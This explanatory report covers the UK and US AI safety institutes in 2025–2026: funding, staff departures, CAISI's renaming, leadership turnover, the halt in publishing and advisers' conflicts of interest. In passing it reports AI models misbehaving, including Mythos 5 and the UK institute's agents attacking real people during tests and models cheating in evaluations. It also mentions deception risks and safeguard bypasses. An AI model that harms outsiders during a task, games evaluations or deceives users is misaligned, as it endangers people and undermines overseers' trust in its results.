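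The founders explain at length why they did not join an AI company, partly because they want to be able to speak loudly if their research shows that alignment is very hard. They do not give equivalent reasons for leaving government. The scale of their plans was probably one reason, because they wanted to raise $100–150 million at first and perhaps ten times as much later, mainly to pay for AI systems that would do much of the research, and no team inside a £66 million institute could expect that much money.

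They got slightly more than they had asked for. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, agreed to provide up to $160 million as Resolution's only initial funder. Of this, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The full grant is worth about £119 million at the exchange rate newspapers used in October 2026.

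| | Amount in pounds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution's grant | About £119 million, of which £80 million is certain | One alignment organisation |
| UK AISI's advertised budget | £66 million a year | All of its testing and research |
| The Alignment Project | Over £27 million | 60 outside projects |
| The Treasury's promise of October 2026 | £120 million | Additional money for UK AISI |

A single donor therefore offered Irving's new organisation almost exactly as much as the Treasury offered the whole institute in additional funding. Neither sum has a published time span, so the annual amounts could differ considerably. The grant is also more than four times the funding of the Alignment Project, which the same researchers had run for the government.

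The donor was also faster. Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed the money six weeks after their first conversation. The Alignment Project made its first awards more than six months after its launch. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, which had to judge hundreds of applications in an open competition, while Coefficient Giving was considering one group of well-known researchers. Taxpayers have good reasons to prefer the slower method, but those reasons may not apply to a researcher who expects superintelligence within three years.

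Resolution promises salaries "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though it will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Its announcement gives no figures. The institute's maximum salary below senior leadership was £145,000 (about $195,000), which is already high for a nonprofit or a university. Resolution can probably offer experienced researchers more, but Berkeley's higher living costs will absorb part of the difference.

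Companies still give the institute access to models before release, an advantage that money may not buy. Resolution expects that it may need strong security to see the most advanced models at all. A company may even be unable to share a model if others also decide who gets access. Irving still advises the institute, but that does not entitle his new employer to use its access.

Resolution also acknowledges that it may worsen the field's shortage of experienced researchers by trying to recruit the same people as everyone else. It does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. Irving recommends the institute to people early in their careers, so the British government could end up training researchers whom Resolution then hires with an American donor's money.

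### What remains of the alignment team

The institute kept its alignment team. In October 2026 it was advertising for someone to lead the team's work on "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations", and for engineers and scientists to join a separate Alignment Red Team, which tests whether models misbehave. That month it also published its long investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a cyber test. The part of alignment research that examines what existing models will do seems to be doing well.

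The theoretical part is much weaker. Its best-known researchers have gone, and by August the institute thought another round of the Alignment Project that year was unlikely. The title of the advertised post suggests work on AI agents that is more practical than the proofs Irving's team had hoped to produce, though a job title is weak evidence. Some of the 60 funded projects will continue the theoretical work at universities, but most of the institute's own work on debate has probably moved to Resolution.

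No one appears to have taken over from Irving as chief scientist either. The institute's leaders include two scientists. Christopher Summerfield works mainly on AI's effects on people, and the institute has not presented Pawan Mudigonda as Irving's successor. In October it was still inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors.

Irving's departure shows how much a public programme can depend on a few people. Not many people could lead a programme on debate, and several of those who could had worked in the same office. If a team testing for biological or cyber misuse left, specialists elsewhere in government could take over its work.

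### The rules on jobs after government

British officials who leave for outside jobs are subject to the Business Appointment Rules for up to two years. The rules are meant to stop officials from doing favours for a future employer, taking confidential information with them, or using their contacts to give the employer an unfair advantage. An official may have to ask permission to take a job if, for example, they had dealings with the new employer or saw its competitors' commercial secrets. The government can then impose a waiting period, forbid the person to lobby former colleagues, or restrict the work they do.

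Departments handle most cases themselves, except those of ministers and the most senior officials. ACOBA, the committee that reviewed Sunak's move to Anthropic, advised on those until October 2025, when the government abolished it and divided its duties between the Civil Service Commission, which covers senior officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. The rules are a condition of employment rather than a law, so they are difficult to enforce against someone who has already left.

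At the institute, they matter most for staff who leave to join AI companies. A tester may have seen unreleased models from several competing developers and know which safeguards failed, which any of those developers would find useful. A move to a nonprofit that sells nothing and publishes most of its research is much less worrying. Neither Irving's essay nor Resolution's announcement mentions any conditions on his move. Given his rank, the decision was probably up to his own department.

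His advisory role is more likely to create a conflict of interest, because it continues while he runs an organisation that could want grants, data or introductions from the institute. Paul Christiano's double role at the Taskforce in 2023 raised the same problem. The institute could avoid repeating it by publishing what Irving advises on and keeping him out of any decision that affects Resolution.

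## The US institute after January 2025: renaming, dismissals and White House oversight

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025. The institute, which Biden had created, survived, but it lost the order that had given it some of its duties. The administration did not immediately say what it wanted the institute to do. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. She called the institute's future "bright" in a farewell post, Dastin reported for Reuters.

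The following week, Vice-President Vance told the Paris AI summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The institute's staff were not invited, according to Axios (2025). NIST had no permanent director because Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year.

### The staffing cuts of early 2025

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its staff, and that this would gut the institute. The planned cuts targeted employees on probation, which in US agencies typically means their first year. Meyer's (2025) *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* explained that most of the institute's staff were that new. The administration was dismissing new employees across the federal government, so the institute's researchers were at risk mainly because they were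 recent hires, regardless of their views on AI.

The actual cut was much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked on the government's semiconductor programme. None of the 73 were technical staff, so the institute's model testers apparently kept their jobs.

It is unclear why the cut shrank. Several advocacy groups had protested, and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the plan "a gift to China". The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may also have objected, since he had told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST had some of the world's greatest scientists and that they understood AI. The figure of 73 excludes resignations. The Associated Press story on ABC News in November 2026 mentioned departures from the center but gave no number.

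### Lutnick's new name and new tasks

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This description did not fit the institute, which had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone. Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's order, under which Commerce was to collect the results of developers' own attempts to break their models' safeguards.

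Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop thought the main role was "more or less the same". Americans for Responsible Innovation also thought the core mission continued (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), but it had campaigned to save the institute and so had an interest in calling the result a success. Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

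They were describing different parts of the same task list. The center would still test American models by agreement with their developers and look for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Most of the new tasks were about other countries. Lutnick told the center to assess foreign AI systems and their adoption, look for "malign foreign influence" in them, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Trump's AI Action Plan added to the work, and by December 2025 the center had seventeen assignments under the plan. One of the projects NIST cited was measuring "foreign political bias" in models.

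The center's evaluations of Chinese models became its most visible work. It published critical findings about DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and evaluated the company's V4 Pro in spring 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The four-month gap in cyber ability is within the range that the UK institute reported in July.

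NIST (2026) compares American and Chinese models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half the tasks has even odds. With 400 more points, its odds would be ten to one, so it would solve about 91% of the tasks.

The center also found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models. But it warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around even robust safeguards. Official criticism of Chinese models helps the American companies that compete with them. The tests also help anyone worried about catastrophic misuse, because they show how soon an ability that closed models keep behind safeguards becomes available without those safeguards.

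National-security testing also expanded. Lutnick's list had put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations, but its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies could take part in the tests.

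### What happened to "safety" and "alignment"

The center's name, its task list and the names of the groups around it no longer include the word "safety". The table shows the wording before and after.

| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| The body itself | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Aim of its agreements with companies | "advance the science of AI safety" | "advance the state of AI security" |
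| NIST's group of outside partners | AI Safety Institute Consortium | Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| International network of institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science |

NIST said the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, would provide for research on "safety risks" and feedback on possible safety improvements. The May 2026 announcement does not use the word "safety". The consortium dropped the word from its name at the end of that month, when NIST said the group would focus on innovation and adoption (The National (2026)). The consortium kept some of its earlier work and formed six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI.

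The word "alignment" was less prominent to begin with. Even Paul Christiano's 2024 job description left it out. It is also missing from Lutnick's task list, the December 2025 appeal for recruits and NIST's page for the center under its present name, CAISI.

The task list still includes the possibility that a model might deceive its users, but the center is supposed to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in systems made by America's adversaries. An alignment researcher would want to look for it in American models too, because a model can learn to deceive people without any foreign government planning it. In practice, the center seems to have done some work of this kind under the heading of measurement. Its research blog includes a post on models that cheat in evaluations, a problem the UK institute also treats as important.

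### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. At OpenAI he had studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, a central problem in alignment. His appointment would have put an alignment researcher in charge of the center.

The White House pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, Ian Duncan reported in the Washington Post, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* gave the same reason. A milder account appeared in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, where Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Commerce had selected Chris Fall for the job while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns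 for his "willingness to serve" and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts of whether Burns had started work differ less than they seem to, because a new employee can easily spend four days on forms and briefings, which could be described as either onboarding or being on the job. The Daily Signal first wrote that Burns would leave the center, then corrected the story, which suggests that he had not formally taken over. The Associated Press later wrote that the director had been "hired and then fired within days", which is closer to the Post's version.

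The more important disagreement is over who made the decision. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October 2026 report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center six months earlier, in about April. If the date is right, the White House already had a say in running the center when Burns lost the job, and Commerce may have only announced a decision made elsewhere. The Post's account therefore seems more likely on this point, although its explanation of the motive still depends on anonymous sources.

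### Whether the objection was to a company or a community

The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time. Talks over the Pentagon's use of the company's models in classified settings had broken down earlier in the year. Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that lawsuits followed and that the White House had considered an executive order to weed the company out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the Pentagon dispute partly to personal dislike between the negotiators.

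There is also evidence of hostility to the wider safety community. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his term for a supposed billion-dollar plot by a network of effective altruists (Roytburg (2025)). Six days before the Daily Signal's story about Burns, the Washington Examiner published its documents on Jason Matheny's hiring in the Biden White House and claimed that the people he hired had pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council before Burns was selected, but Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing Sacks's work inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

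Christiano's case helps distinguish between the two explanations. His ties to effective altruism were closer and better known than anything reported about Burns, and had caused a public dispute in 2024. If the administration had wanted to remove the safety community from the center, he would have been the obvious person to start with, yet he kept a post there. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024, so a past connection to the company was evidently not disqualifying.

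This comparison is imperfect because Christiano was an adviser, while Burns would have been the center's public face. Officials may accept a background in an adviser that they would reject in a director. The people who made the decision may also have seen little difference between Anthropic and the safety community. Former OpenAI researchers worried about safety founded Anthropic, and the Examiner's article treated the company, its investors and the nonprofits as parts of one network.

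There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate about Burns, because he would have overseen tests of models from his recent employer and its competitors. A director cannot easily stay out of every decision about one of the largest developers. Nobody in the administration appears to have given this reason in public. The most likely explanation is still that Burns's connection to Anthropic counted against him, and suspicion of the safety community may have made this worse.

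The government was still using Anthropic's products. In the same week, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations could then access.

### The order to stop publishing

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In Fall's first weeks, Commerce announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and he described the center's independent measurements as essential. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the testing of cyber abilities to other agencies.

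The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a 9 June Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

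The Journal also reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models while they put the order into effect. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The center would continue to test models and share its findings inside the government.

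Secrecy is easier to defend for a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a system than for a summary of how well the model did, which a company often publishes itself. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the executive order but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued in the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that open findings helped other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

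An incident that month illustrates the drawback of silence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut them down for everyone. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government was worried about a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the risk was no different from that of other models already on sale. Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic then announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). The public therefore learned of the government's technical judgement from Anthropic, the company whose safeguards had been tested.

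Despite the halt, the center released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model or briefly relaxed the order. The GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest on the center's main page after the center changed its name to CAISSI in the autumn, and in November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. By then members of Congress had been asking why for about three months.

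The order increased the secrecy around the center's work on American models, which the public had seen little of even before June. Some of the center's evaluations were of unreleased models, and its well-known reports since the renaming were about Chinese models.

### Fall's resignation and the acting director

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that his appointment had always been temporary, but the department had announced him in April as the next director without mentioning a time limit. He does not seem to have given a public reason for leaving, so it is unknown whether the halt in publication contributed.

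Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of the center. He had taken over as director of NIST only three weeks earlier and now ran both. Commerce expected to announce a permanent replacement within weeks, but there was still none sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its story.

| Person | Position | Period | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
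| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | February 2024 to February 2025 | Lawyer and White House adviser |
| Collin Burns | Chosen as director | A few days in April 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | Director | April to July 2026 | Senior Energy Department official |
| Arvind Raman | Acting director | Since July 2026 | University engineering dean, director of NIST |

Rapid turnover at the top matters most to outside partners when cooperation is voluntary. A company that gives the center an unreleased model without safeguards has to trust the people who receive it, and between April and July it would have dealt with three different heads or prospective heads. The agreements continued throughout, probably because companies had worked with the same technical staff since the Biden administration.

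### Officials who answer to the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people who made decisions about AI. The report did not name the officials being moved.

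In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials of the center to report informally to a White House office. This could be a reduced version of the October plan or a first step towards it. Either way, the testing staff would formally remain part of NIST while some of their leaders reported to the president's staff.

Critics fear that the White House could change or bury results that embarrass AI companies, which the government has largely left to police themselves. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy in the public's interest. The Associated Press reported no examples of altered findings. But Cairncross had already helped to stop the center from publishing, which is one strong piece of evidence for the critics' concern.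 An official who reported to him would be unlikely to persuade him to release an awkward result.

Supporters say being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's budget is small for the work it does, and other agencies are more likely to act on its warnings if the White House is asking for them. Britain similarly moved its own institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but the institute kept publishing, and the following month it released the report on its own agents attacking outsiders. So a government can bring its testers closer to political leaders without silencing them, as long as somebody protects their right to publish, but the American center currently has no such protection.

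The center's role in wider policy is also unsettled. In September Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration had not said how it would monitor them. In October, after meeting the heads of AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The center could be the obvious body to check whether the companies keep their promises, or the intelligence agencies could take over that work.

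### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Christiano worked at the center under both presidents, but his title changed from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser. *Paul Christiano*, a profile from MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, also lists him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, so he was probably advising the government part-time.

In September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a significant share of it. He became a member of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation praised him as an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Christiano said that alignment remained a difficult technical problem and that the committee's responsibility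 was more important than ever.

According to a footnote to the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself as a government adviser from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The second exclusion covers other companies' models too, with good reason, because an evaluator could help OpenAI just as much by being harsh to Anthropic or Google.

Federal law generally forbids officials from working on matters that would affect the finances of an organisation whose board they sit on, so some recusal was unavoidable. The recusal deals well with the most obvious danger, that Christiano might influence a test result in OpenAI's favour, but it is less clear about general work. If he advises on a voluntary standard for every developer, OpenAI will have to decide whether to follow it, and it is unclear from the footnote whether that makes the standard an OpenAI-related matter.

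It also cannot remove what he already knows. Christiano spent more than two years at a body that tests companies' unreleased models, and the foundation's announcement mentions his work on evaluations. He may have learned about weaknesses in the models of OpenAI's competitors. Confidentiality rules forbid him to share this information, but he could hardly forget it when OpenAI's safety committee compares the company's safeguards with those of others. The competitors would have good reason to ask what he saw and whether NIST reviewed the appointment in advance.

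The arrangement is looser than the one he accepted in 2024, when he gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust before entering government. A part-time adviser can reasonably keep more outside roles than a head of AI safety who runs the tests. But the recusal keeps the center's best-known alignment researcher out of its main work, designing and running tests, which Commerce had hired him to do. The center can still ask his advice on other subjects, such as measurement methods.

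The administration reportedly rejected Burns as director because he had worked for Anthropic, yet it kept Christiano as an adviser while he held a position of authority at OpenAI. The difference in rank explains some of this, and nobody outside government knows who approved Christiano's arrangement. Still, the two decisions fit an objection to Anthropic much better than a general objection to people from the safety community or the AI industry.

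### What Congress might change for evaluators

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

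None of these proposals is law, and any of them would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If one passed, evaluators would no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill, and they would probably need many more staff than $10 million a year can pay for. They would also need stricter rules on outside interests. A company might accept a part-time adviser to a voluntary testing program sitting on its competitor's board, but it would be much less likely to accept this if the adviser worked for a regulator that could block its next model.
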